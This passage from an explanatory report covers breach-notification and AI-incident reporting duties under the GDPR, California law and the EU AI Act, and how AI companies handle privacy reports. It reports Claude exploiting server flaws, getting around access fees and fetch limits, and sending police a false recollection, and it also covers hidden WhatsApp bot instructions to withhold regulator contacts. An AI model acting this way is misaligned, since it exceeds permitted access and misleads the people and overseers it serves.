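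| Tuesday 16:00 | The developer tells Homewise | Homewise must notify by Friday 16:00 |
| Wednesday 10:00 | The developer finds that the Homewise customer received the letter meant for Briefly's customer, and tells Briefly | Briefly must notify by Saturday 10:00 |

Homewise learned of the problem only on Tuesday afternoon, but it has the earlier notification deadline because the stranger in the screenshot was its customer. The original report went to Briefly, but Briefly's own duty to notify concerns a different letter, which its customer never saw.

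The EDPB's guidelines treat a controller as aware once its processor has informed it. To prevent this from becoming a loophole, Article 33(2) requires the processor to notify the controller without undue delay, and the EDPB recommends doing so promptly and adding details later. The developer doesn't need to assess the risk to Homewise's customer first, because that is Homewise's job. If the developer had also told Briefly on Tuesday that two answers had been swapped, Briefly would have had good reason to suspect that its own customer's letter had gone to the wrong person. Briefly would then have been safer counting the notification period from Tuesday.

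Briefly's deadline falls on a Saturday and doesn't move to Monday, because the EU's general rules on time limits don't extend a period counted in hours to the next working day.

Homewise may also have to send more than one notice. If it has no establishment in the EU, the one-stop shop doesn't apply to it, and according to Digital Policy Alert, having a representative in a member state doesn't change that. The EDPB adopted the final version of this guidance on 28 March 2023, five days after OpenAI's notice to Ireland, but it had published a draft the previous October.

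The roles change if the developer finds that the model memorized the woman's details. The developer chose the training data for its own purposes, so it is normally the controller for that data. It can't leave the decision about whether to notify to Briefly, and if the disclosure was a breach, it has its own 72-hour deadline to notify. The same is true of a leak in a consumer app that the developer runs itself.

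### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would extend the deadline for notifying the authority from 72 to 96 hours and require this notification only for breaches likely to cause a high risk, which is already the threshold for telling the people affected.

| Likely risk to people | Authority, current law | Authority, under the proposal | People affected, under both |
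|---|---|---|---|
| No likely risk | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| Some risk, but not high | Notice within 72 hours | No notice | No notice |
| High risk | Notice within 72 hours | Notice within 96 hours | Notice without undue delay, with exceptions |

In an article by the law firm White & Case (2026), the lawyer Hickman welcomes the extra day to notify but expects it to make very little difference for most companies, because first reports will still be brief and the details will follow later.

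The higher threshold matters more. If Homewise judged that its customer faced some risk but not a high one, current law would require it to notify the authority by Friday, while the proposal would only require it to record the breach. If OpenAI was right that its 2023 leak did not pose a high risk, the proposal would not have required it to notify any authority.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, support the change. They said in February 2026 that it could significantly cut administrative work without reducing protection, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). Their view deserves weight because they see what companies send them.

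Still, the change would remove a useful check. At present, an authority that receives a notice can disagree with the company about the risk and order it to tell the people affected. Under the proposal, a company that wrongly decided the risk wasn't high would tell neither the authority nor those people. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft, would still require the company to document the breach, but the authority would need some reason to ask for the document. This is a serious drawback with AI assistants, because the companies hold nearly all the evidence and the person whose data was disclosed may never hear about it.

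The June draft also calls for lists of circumstances in which a breach is or isn't likely to cause a high risk. The lists could help with swapped answers and misdirected emails, but they wouldn't settle whether memorized output is a breach.

Under another part of the proposal, a developer that finds sensitive data, such as health information, in a model and can't reasonably remove it would have to protect it from disclosure to third parties. The Commission also proposed safeguards for "residually retained data" in AI models generally, though its wording calls for protection "against non-disclosure", which must be a drafting mistake. Rules like these would be based on the premise that a model can retain personal data. They would also strengthen the argument that reproducing the data is a security failure, since the developer would have a specific legal duty to prevent the disclosure.

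The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the 96-hour deadline but changes which breaches companies must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Lexie White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. The Council also wants companies to send their notices through a portal in each member state instead of the single EU portal the Commission had proposed.

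The Council and the European Parliament can't begin negotiations until Parliament has agreed its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, a news item published by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv on 7 December 2026, reports that Parliament has paused its internal talks because its largest group, the EPP, is divided. The 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold therefore still apply, so a company that reported a leak after 96 hours in December 2026 would normally be a day late.

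## Notification duties in the United States and under AI incident laws

Suppose again that a leak between users put a woman's name, street address and mobile number at the end of a stranger's letter. Under the GDPR, the company would probably have to notify a regulator within 72 hours. If she lives in California and the GDPR doesn't apply, the state's breach law wouldn't require the company to tell anyone, even after it proved the leak.

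All 50 US states have breach notification laws, but no general federal one covers private companies. The state laws typically apply only to listed types of data, whereas the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. They also typically require that an unauthorised person acquired the data, though in some states, including New York, unauthorised access is enough.

### What is on California's list

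California's statute is section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, and GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reproduces the current text. A business must notify a California resident if it reasonably believes that an unauthorised person has acquired the resident's unencrypted "personal information". A username or email address counts if it comes with the password or security answer that opens an online account. Otherwise, the data must include the person's surname and first name or initial, together with at least one of these:

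- a Social Security, driver's licence, passport or similar government number
- a financial account or card number, with any code needed to get into the account
- medical or health insurance information
- biometric data, genetic data or data from number-plate readers

The list doesn't include home addresses or phone numbers, so the statute wouldn't have required notice when Grok gave out home addresses or when chatbots gave phone numbers to strangers, wherever the data came from.

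| Data disclosed | Does the list cover it? |
|---|---|
| Name, home address and mobile number, as in the letter of complaint | No |
| Name, email, payment address, card type, expiry date and last four digits, as in the March 2023 ChatGPT leak | Probably not, because the card number was incomplete |
| A stranger's chat titles, from the same leak | Only if they included the person's name and something on the list, such as an illness |
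| A named person's medication or miscarriage, stored by a memory feature | Yes |
| A stranger's bank statement, as the Instinct user may have seen | Only if the account number would give access without a code, or the code was there too |
| Messages from a victim's Gmail account, as in Check Point's demonstration | Depends on the messages; a named person's test results would count |

California's current statute would probably not have required notice of the best-documented leak from an AI assistant, although regulators in Italy and South Korea fined OpenAI for failing to report it to them.

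A leaked conversation is probably most likely to fall within the statute because it contains medical information. People tell assistants about their health, and few have a reason to type in a Social Security number. The definition covers "any information regarding an individual's medical history, mental or physical condition", followed by treatment or diagnosis by a health care professional. The more natural reading is that only treatment and diagnosis must involve a professional, though a company could argue that the requirement applies to the whole list. If a server fault sends a stranger a man's message to an assistant about his depression, with his name attached, he should get a notice.

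The statute protects residents whether or not they are customers. If a user writes about her sister's cancer, gives the sister's full name, and that message leaks, the company owes the sister a notice. It may have no way to contact her. For such cases the statute allows a substitute: an email if the company has an address, a notice on its website for 30 days, and an announcement to major statewide media. Public notice makes little sense for one person, so the company would do better to ask the user for her sister's address and send a letter.

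A business must give notice about data on the list only if there was a breach, which the statute defines as unauthorised acquisition of data that the business maintains. A misdirected answer usually stays in the recipient's chat history, so it would be hard to deny that he acquired it. It is less clear whether he acquired a billing page that disappears when he reloads it. A Social Security number that the assistant invented isn't data that the business maintained, even if it belongs to a real person.

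Memorization is harder to classify, as it is under the GDPR. If a model reproduces a named man's Social Security number from a public web page, the developer can argue that it maintains weights, not his number, and that the number wasn't confidential anyway. Both arguments are much weaker if the model learned the number from another user's chats. In either case, the developer couldn't rely on the statute's exemption for public information, which covers only government records.

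Some health data has its own breach rules. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and companies that handle data for them, and sets a 60-day limit for notifying patients. A hospital whose notice meets HIPAA's content rules doesn't have to use California's format, but it must still meet the state's other requirements. HIPAA generally doesn't apply to what people type into a consumer assistant, but the Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule may apply if the assistant imports and stores their medical records.

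### Thirty days to tell the people affected

Until the end of 2025, California set no fixed deadline for notifying residents of a data breach. The law required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay" (FindLaw, 2025). Since 1 January 2026, SB 446 has required notice within 30 calendar days of discovery or notification of the breach, according to Data Protection Report (2025). A company that has to notify more than 500 residents must also send the state's attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying the residents.

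Suppose a company discovers on 2 March 2026 that a fault has exposed the medical details of 600 Californians. It must notify them by 1 April. If it does so on the last day, it has until 16 April to send the sample notice to the attorney general, who may therefore learn of the leak 45 days after the company did. Under the GDPR, the company would normally have had to notify the supervisory authority by 5 March.

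California's law covers a much narrower range of data than the GDPR, but unlike the GDPR, it requires companies to notify the people affected even if the breach is unlikely to harm them. A company that sent one man's diagnosis to one harmless stranger would have to tell him in California, but might not have to under the GDPR. Companies must notify the attorney general only of larger breaches.

A company may take longer than 30 days if law enforcement needs it to, or "as necessary to determine the scope of the breach" and repair the system. Before the bill passed, the law firm Fisher Phillips saw signs that the bill's author might remove the exception for determining the scope, as New York had done in 2024, but the exception stayed in. It could matter a lot for AI assistants, because finding out who received whose answers may take months if the logs are poor. But a company that has already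 identified 50 of the people affected would struggle to justify delaying their notices as necessary while it looks for the others.

A company that maintains data for somebody else must tell the data's owner "immediately following discovery". In the earlier example of two letter-writing services using the same developer's model, the developer would have to tell Homewise at once that one of its customers' letters had been disclosed. Homewise would then have 30 days to notify the customer if the letter contained any of the listed types of data.

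### AI systems that can output personal information

California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), defines personal information much more broadly, as anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular resident or household, including names and postal addresses. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), which took effect on 1 January 2025 according to EPIC, added that such information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

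AB 1008 affects people's rights under the CCPA, such as the right to ask a company to delete their data, but it doesn't create a duty to notify anyone. The breach statute has its own definition of personal information, which AB 1008 didn't change.

It is unclear how much the bill changed. Mahoney's 2024 memo to the board of the state's privacy agency, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, described it as reiterating the existing definition. Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, point out that the bill leaves "systems" undefined and doesn't settle whether a model itself contains personal information. An analysis for the state Assembly suggested that a company could comply with a deletion request by filtering the system's output, among other methods. But a filter might not be enough if the model does contain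 the data. As Francis and colleagues note, a filter also requires the company to keep the person's details to recognise them.

The phrase "capable of outputting" favours the view that a filter can be enough, since a system that reliably blocks a person's address arguably can't output it. That would hold only where the filter works. OpenAI's block on certain names, for example, didn't cover its API.

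The CCPA's exemption for publicly available information further limits how much AB 1008 can help people whose details were online. The exemption covers government records, anything that a business reasonably believes the person or "widely distributed media" lawfully made available to the public, and details that the person told somebody else without restricting the audience. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft of AB 1008 would have denied the exemption to information gathered by automated mass scraping. That draft also listed neural network weights as a possible format for personal information. Neither provision is in the final bill.

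If the people in the earlier cases had lived in California, the exemption would probably have covered James Gray's number, which he had put on his website, and the professor's address, which came from property records. It is less clear whether it would have covered the addresses that Grok took from a data broker. A broker's site may not count as widely distributed media, but brokers get some of their data from government records. The exemption is a poor fit for an invented murder conviction, because nobody had made that information public. The CCPA also exempts information that is a matter of public concern, but only if it is truthful.

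### Reporting duties written for AI

Newer laws require companies to report serious incidents involving AI, whether or not any personal data is involved.

| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline for the first report | When it applies | Would a disclosure of personal data count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | A serious incident caused by a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably no effect before 2 December 2027 | Possibly, if the system is high-risk |
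| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The underlying legal duty since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Possibly, if it is large or grave |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 | Almost never |

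### Serious incidents under Article 73

The AI Act defines four kinds of harm as serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a disclosure that infringes the GDPR fits the last category, at least on a literal reading. On that reading, disclosing a single phone number could be a serious incident. Legislators probably didn't intend this, but the Act sets no threshold for how grave an infringement must be. DLA Piper (2025) describes many of the definition's terms as undefined or vague.

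The Article 73 duty wouldn't apply to most assistants because it covers only providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess credit. A general assistant that drafts letters isn't a high-risk system.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed much of the Act in July 2026, kept that date but delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 is in force but probably has no systems to apply to. Even afterwards, systems already on the market by then will mostly stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly.

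Suppose that in 2028 a newly launched recruitment assistant shows an employer the health details of another employer's applicant. The provider may have to report this under the EU AI Act within 15 days. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline also applies, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. If the provider also developed the underlying model, the AI Act report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Otherwise it goes to the national authority of the country where the incident occurred.

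Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and so might hide the cause. A provider that wants to retrain the model should report first and keep a copy of the old version. Blocking the applicant's details in the output looks safer, since it contains the disclosure without changing the model.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

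Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets the fixed deadlines in the table, and the Commission lets developers show compliance by following the code, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Cooley, another law firm, confirms that the July 2026 changes didn't delay these duties.

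This is the AI incident duty most likely to cover a disclosure by an ordinary assistant today. Its 15-day list includes infringements of fundamental rights, and the duty isn't limited to high-risk systems. Reporting the disclosure of one person's phone number would be strange under rules about systemic risk. A report would be much easier to justify if a developer found that its model gave out the current home addresses of thousands of private people.

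The code requires the developer to describe the chain of events and the model's involvement, and eventually to analyse the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs behind them. These requirements are easy to apply to memorized data but hard to apply to the 2023 caching fault, because the language model played no part in it. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a leak between users is clearly a breach, but whether memorized output counts as one is disputed. A developer therefore can't assume that an incident it doesn't have to report under one set of rules is exempt under the other.

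After the first report, the developer must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep its records for at least five years. act legal notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Garante initially treated OpenAI's emails to users as an admission of high risk, which gave OpenAI some reason to share that doubt.

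### Critical safety incidents in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals the model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
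- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law excludes risks from information publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form.

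Disclosures of personal data almost never come close to meeting SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. If an assistant gave a violent man his former partner's new address and he killed her, the developer would have nothing to report under SB 53. The 24-hour deadline wouldn't apply either, because it covers only incidents that already meet the definition. This limit is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but the breach statute's list of covered data doesn't include the address either, so neither law would require the developer to tell anyone.

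The rules for reporting theft of a model's weights differ widely. If the weights contain memorized personal data, the developer may have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR. Under the EU code, the developer has five days to report the theft, whether or not the weights contain personal data. Under SB 53, the developer must report the theft only if someone is hurt or if it also counts as another kind of incident covered by the law.

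The public will learn little from SB 53 reports because it can't obtain them through records requests. Copies shared with state legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, starting on 1 January 2027. California's attorney general, by contrast, posts the sample breach notices online with the companies' names.

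## How AI companies receive and answer these reports

Most notification deadlines start only when a company knows about a disclosure, and companies often learn of disclosures from outsiders. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all have channels for complaints about personal data in an assistant's answer. Most of these channels are meant for people who want something removed or corrected, so they work less well for reporting a possible leak.

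### Where to complain

OpenAI describes its removal procedure in the most detail. Applicants use its privacy portal and must supply the details they want removed, links to the chats that contain them, precise reasons, and proof of identity such as a government ID.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives two routes for objections and corrections. A Gemini user can choose "Report legal issue" from the menu below an answer. The other route is a request through Google's Help Centre, which anyone outside the conversation would have to use. Anthropic asks people to send as much detail as they can, including screenshots, the prompt and any web addresses in the answer. xAI's (2025) addendum for Europe directs users and non-users to the same privacy portal.

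Meta's form is the hardest to find. Saltman, in *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, counts nine steps and three pop-ups to reach it from inside Facebook, though his company sells tools for deleting social media posts, so he has a reason to make Meta's own route look useless. The form has one checkbox, for people concerned that their personal information appeared in an AI response. An older version had three options, including one for deleting information that Meta had obtained from third parties, according to Tom's Guide's *How to stop Facebook from training its AI on your data*. Somebody in James Gray's position needs the remaining option, because deleting a number from the training data wouldn't remove it from a model that had already learned it.

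| Company | Route for a user | Route for anyone else | What the company asks for | Stated grounds for refusal | Date of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Privacy portal | Same portal | The details, chat links, reasons, proof of identity, contact email | Any lawful reason, after weighing privacy against free expression and the public interest | Undated |
| Google | "Report legal issue" below the answer, or the Help Centre | Help Centre | Not listed in the notice | Not listed in the notice | Updated 26 October 2026 |
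| Anthropic | Contact the company | Same | Name, email, screenshots or details of the answer, prompt, web addresses | Any lawful reason, such as a public interest in the information | Undated |
| Meta | Data subject rights form | Same form; the older version needed no login | Personal details | Depends on local law | Undated, as described by Saltman |
| xAI | Privacy portal, or account settings for some rights | Same portal | Possibly proof of identity | Legal obligations or claims; correction may not be feasible | Effective 24 April 2025 |

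The chat link is the most useful detail OpenAI and Anthropic ask for, because it leads an investigator to the stored conversation. It is also the hardest for a bystander to get. Fernando, the Spanish engineer, would have had to ask an angry pharmacy customer for one, and a share link would also have put his number on a new web page. Anthropic accepts screenshots, which would suit him better.

OpenAI requires identification from people who ask it to remove their personal details. This will annoy someone whose address ChatGPT has just given to a stranger, because they have to send the same company their passport. But without some check, anyone could pretend to be a critic or a politician and have that person's details removed.

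OpenAI weighs nine factors, including the person's role in public life, the accuracy and age of the information, and the effect on their safety. Fernando's request should easily succeed because he is a private individual and the answers connecting him with pharmacies were false. The professor whose home address came from property records has a harder case because OpenAI also considers whether information comes from an official register and whether people still need access to it, although it doesn't treat any factor as decisive.

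Anthropic and Meta warn that they may be unable to find a particular person's information in their training data because they don't link it to individuals. This explanation is reasonable for a common name like John Smith, since a search would return thousands of people, but it is much weaker for a phone number. Anthropic says only that its ability to identify personal information in training data is limited, whereas Meta says it offers no way to access, correct or delete that information.

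Few people seem to use some of these routes. In 2025, xAI's privacy team received 65 deletion requests, 20 requests to know what data the company held and no correction requests from people who identified themselves as Californians. It completed all 85. But that December, Harrison Dupré found Grok giving out private people's home addresses. People whose addresses appear in a stranger's chat usually never find out, so they don't complain.

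### What a bug bounty covers

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Someone who finds a stranger's data in an answer may turn to one because security staff read the reports and can often reach the logs. OpenAI originally excluded most such reports. Its 2023 rules, quoted by TechTarget, put the content of prompts and responses out of scope unless it had a "directly verifiable security impact". The reporter usually can't verify that impact because the evidence is on OpenAI's servers.

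The rules are broader now. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second programme for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities, and its two bounty teams can pass reports to each other. Under the current rules, reports of disclosed personal data would probably go to these places:

| What the reporter found | Treatment by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| A way to reach data beyond the user's own permissions | Security bounty |
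| Planted text that makes an agent leak a user's sensitive data | Safety bounty, if it works at least half the time |
| A prompt that makes the model repeat memorized private details | Safety bounty at OpenAI's discretion, if it could directly harm users and has a clear fix |
| A jailbreak that returns details anyone can easily find with a search engine | Out of scope |
| A false statement about a real person | Outside the vulnerability policy; the privacy portal is the obvious route |

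The last row follows from a separate OpenAI policy that excludes hallucinations and other model behaviour from the technical vulnerabilities the company catalogues. This is sensible as long as someone has confirmed that the answer was a hallucination.

The 50% threshold keeps staff from spending time on attacks that rarely work, but it is high for a privacy flaw. The planted instruction that Fairoze and colleagues tested on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 41% of trials. An attack with the same success rate on an OpenAI agent would fall below the threshold, although an attacker who can try repeatedly would need only two or three attempts on average.

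A leak between users may be hard to reproduce. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes using ChatGPT for an ordinary task and receiving what looked like a stranger's file, including health information. He reported it through Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's bug bounty. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. Staff marked a second report as a duplicate. After he filed a third, they reopened the case and told him that a wider internal review had confirmed a technical problem that occurred "only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed it, rated it P1, the most urgent level, and paid him $2,000.

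Uzonyi's account contradicts itself on the most important point. He writes in the abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data was real and belonged to another user, but later writes that OpenAI confirmed neither. The safer reading is that OpenAI found and fixed a fault that may or may not have exposed a patient's record. Even so, this is better evidence than most of the 2026 reports of strangers' conversations provide, because OpenAI acknowledged a problem with its system.

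Uzonyi concludes that nobody should close such a report as unreproducible before checking the company's own records. He is right, because most attempts to reproduce the 2023 caching fault would also have failed. He overstates his case when he suggests that models would rarely invent coherent names, dates and diagnostic codes, but searching the logs takes little effort compared with the harm of missing a leaked medical record.

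At one stage, OpenAI allowed Uzonyi to say publicly only that he had submitted a report and received an award, because it was still analyzing the fault. A company has good reason to withhold technical details until it has finished a repair, but less reason to withhold that a fault existed, which another user with a similar screenshot would want to know.

### Which conversations staff can open

A privacy request or bounty report is only useful if somebody can examine the conversation. Under zero data retention, there may be nothing left to examine, and companies delete some consumer chats quickly too. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats, and chats from users who have turned off the "Keep activity" setting, for 72 hours. It answered Daniel Abraham's complaint 48 days after he sent it. By then, any such chats that contained his number and predated the complaint should have been gone for over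 six weeks.

Staff may also lack permission to open chats that still exist. In September 2025, Anthropic published a post-mortem on three faults that had made Claude's answers worse. The company said its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protected users but made the faults harder to find. The same controls would slow an investigation into a leak, because engineers might need to compare the chat of the person who reported it with those of people who had never complained.

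When an employer provides Claude or another company builds an app on it, Anthropic treats that commercial customer as the data controller. A bystander then has to complain to the customer, but may not know which company it is.

Some of these restrictions do not apply to conversations that users submit as feedback. When a Google user who has turned off "Keep activity" sends feedback, Google also receives up to 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Specially trained teams review this material. Google can keep it for up to three years, separated from the user's account, and use it to improve its machine-learning technologies. Anthropic may also train on conversations submitted as feedback.

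The thumbs-down button is a poor way to report a stranger's personal data. If the man with the letter of complaint presses it, he sends the woman's name, address and phone number to human reviewers and possibly into a later model's training data. He can't agree to that on her behalf. The company also separates the material from his account, which makes it harder to trace the answer or write back to him. A button for reporting personal data would avoid both problems if it sent the chat to investigators and kept it out of training.

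Companies sometimes let people read chats for other purposes. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, September 2026) summarises an investigation by 404 Media into an OpenAI programme codenamed Project Lily. Hundreds of contractors read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies. They don't see usernames, but a summary of the user's memories sometimes appears above the prompt and can indicate where the user may live. OpenAI first runs a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information, but says the filter can miss uncommon identifiers.

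In a similar report about Meta a year earlier, contractors described the private information they could see in users' chats with its AI. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it had "strict policies" on employees' and contractors' access to personal data.

The privacy limits on investigators may be genuine even when contractors read users' chats, because the two need different access. A contractor rating replies can work with a sample of chats that have no names attached, while an investigator needs one particular chat, the account behind it and perhaps other users' accounts. The charge of inconsistency also doesn't fit Anthropic very well, because it told reporters that it uses human review for users who have switched on the relevant setting and that it removes account identifiers first.

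A company that lets hundreds of contractors read chats to improve its product can hardly argue that privacy prevents two or three trained investigators from opening a chat that a user has asked them to look at. The contractors also need a way to report leaks, because they might be the first to notice one, for example if they see a stranger's bank statement in a reply.

When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats, OpenAI didn't answer. After the story appeared, it pointed to a help page. Constantin notes that under the Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling, a company must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipients can't identify them. Hiding usernames from contractors therefore doesn't remove OpenAI's duty to inform users in the EU, though the help page might satisfy that duty.

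### Telling the public

A status page is usually the quickest public notice, but it is meant to show whether a service works. Anthropic's updates during the June 2026 fault didn't address the claims of a leak. A sentence saying whether engineers had checked for answers sent to the wrong users would have helped both customers and Anthropic, assuming the check found none. A post-mortem can explain the cause and how many people were affected, as OpenAI's did in March 2023, but it takes days or weeks to write.

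The companies handled three exposures in 2026 in quite different ways.

On Saturday 25 July, a Reddit user pointed out that a simple Google search returned a long list of shared Claude conversations. Two days later, *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* (Cox, 2026) reported that the conversations included people's addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Other results included a medical report on a named patient and documents with the phone numbers of primary school children, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says your leaked Claude chats are working as intended*.

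Anthropic maintained that nothing had failed. Claude chats are private by default, and each of these was a snapshot that a user had chosen to share at its own web address. Anthropic said that nobody could guess the addresses, that it didn't give search engines a list of them, and that a link reached search results only after somebody had posted it where a search engine could find it.

The critics have the better argument, though all of this may be true and does distinguish the case from a leak between users. Anthropic apparently hadn't used a "noindex" tag, which tells search engines to leave a web page out of their results. Google told reporters that it respects such instructions. Anthropic also knew about the risk, because Forbes had found nearly 600 Claude conversations on Google the previous September. Anthropic said then that it had blocked search engines' crawlers, but Google can list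 a page it has never read if another site links to it.

Users' consent to sharing doesn't settle the matter either, because the patient and the children didn't share the chats. If a clinic employee had shared the medical report, the clinic might have had to report a personal data breach even if Anthropic didn't. Users could find and revoke their links in Claude's settings, but the people named in the chats had no equivalent settings to check. Anthropic offered them no help in its published statement.

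By Monday afternoon the search returned nothing, so the exposure through Google seems to have ended about two days after the Reddit post. Old links still worked, though, and other sites may have kept copies.

Meta responded to a similar problem by suspending the chat-sharing feature for its Muse agent. *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 20 October 2026) reported that researchers had accessed 6,800 shared conversations, including internal company documents. The number exposed could be larger, because that figure covers only the conversations the researchers reached. OpenAI had also withdrawn a feature in 2025, after 404 Media found nearly 100,000 shared ChatGPT conversations on Google. Suspension inconveniences people who share chats on purpose, but it stops new exposures while the company investigates. It doesn't remove copies that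 others have already made.

The third case concerned Claude's own actions. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, the company described four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
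- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) gives one example, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

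This approach would suit many disclosures of personal data. The affected party gets a private notice with the particulars, and the public learns what kind of incident occurred without learning whose data it was. But outsiders can't test Anthropic's judgement that the real-world impact was minimal. A few government agencies are also much easier to notify than a private person whose only known contact detail is the phone number in the answer.

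Publishing the incidents affected the whole industry. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the incidents led to a White House reporting mandate. Other companies could take this as a reason to keep quiet about their own incidents, though they would look worse if those came out later.

A company's first search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluator METR, it found a set that the scan had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and described the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first pass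 flagged 9.2 million transcripts, Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic could search so widely because the transcripts came mostly from its own tests and training. The access controls described in its 2025 post-mortem would restrict an equally broad search of customers' chats, and the company would need to decide whether one stranger's address justified that search. An automated search for the address that showed staff only the matches would intrude on far fewer people than opening the chats one by one.

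### The hidden WhatsApp instructions

If a company refuses or ignores a request, people in the EU can complain to a data protection authority. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI mention this right in their privacy information. In October 2026, WIRED reported that WhatsApp's help pages had contained hidden instructions for a support chatbot, including one not to recommend contacting any data protection authority or other regulator.

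Saltman's company, Redact, found the text. Cornelißen reports in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026) that Redact collected 545 WhatsApp help pages and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. Most were harmless, such as a note that refunds for a paid version go through the app store. The instruction about regulators was on the page about deleting an account. Another block, covering users who mention lawyers or lawsuits, instructed the bot not to quote WhatsApp's privacy policy or interpret laws such as the GDPR, "including when a user raises them directly".

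A WhatsApp spokesperson told WIRED that the text was meant for the chatbot, not users, and had been visible because of a bug the company had since fixed. He said the support bots should give the best guidance about WhatsApp, not legal advice. The text disappeared from all the pages after WIRED asked about it.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the instruction about lawsuits, because a support bot that interprets the GDPR will sometimes get it wrong, but it doesn't justify the instruction about regulators. As Cornelißen argues, telling someone that an authority exists isn't legal advice, and WhatsApp's own European privacy policy names the Irish Data Protection Commission. Perhaps whoever wrote the instruction only wanted to stop the bot from sending people to a regulator over routine account-deletion problems, but the wording covers every complaint.

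Redact didn't test whether the bot followed the notes, so nobody has shown that it withheld this information from a user. Redact also found none on 300 Facebook and Instagram help pages. Users have the right to complain to a data protection authority whether or not a chatbot mentions it, but a user who had never heard of these authorities might have asked the bot where else to turn.

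## Handling one report from first message to closure

In this invented case, a user named Owen reports at 09:05 on a Tuesday that an assistant ended his letter of complaint with the name, street address and mobile number of a stranger, Ruth Calloway. The company he wrote to both develops and runs the assistant, so it holds all the evidence. That makes the case easier than many real ones, but the staff still have to act before they know whether Ruth exists.

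### What published guidance offers

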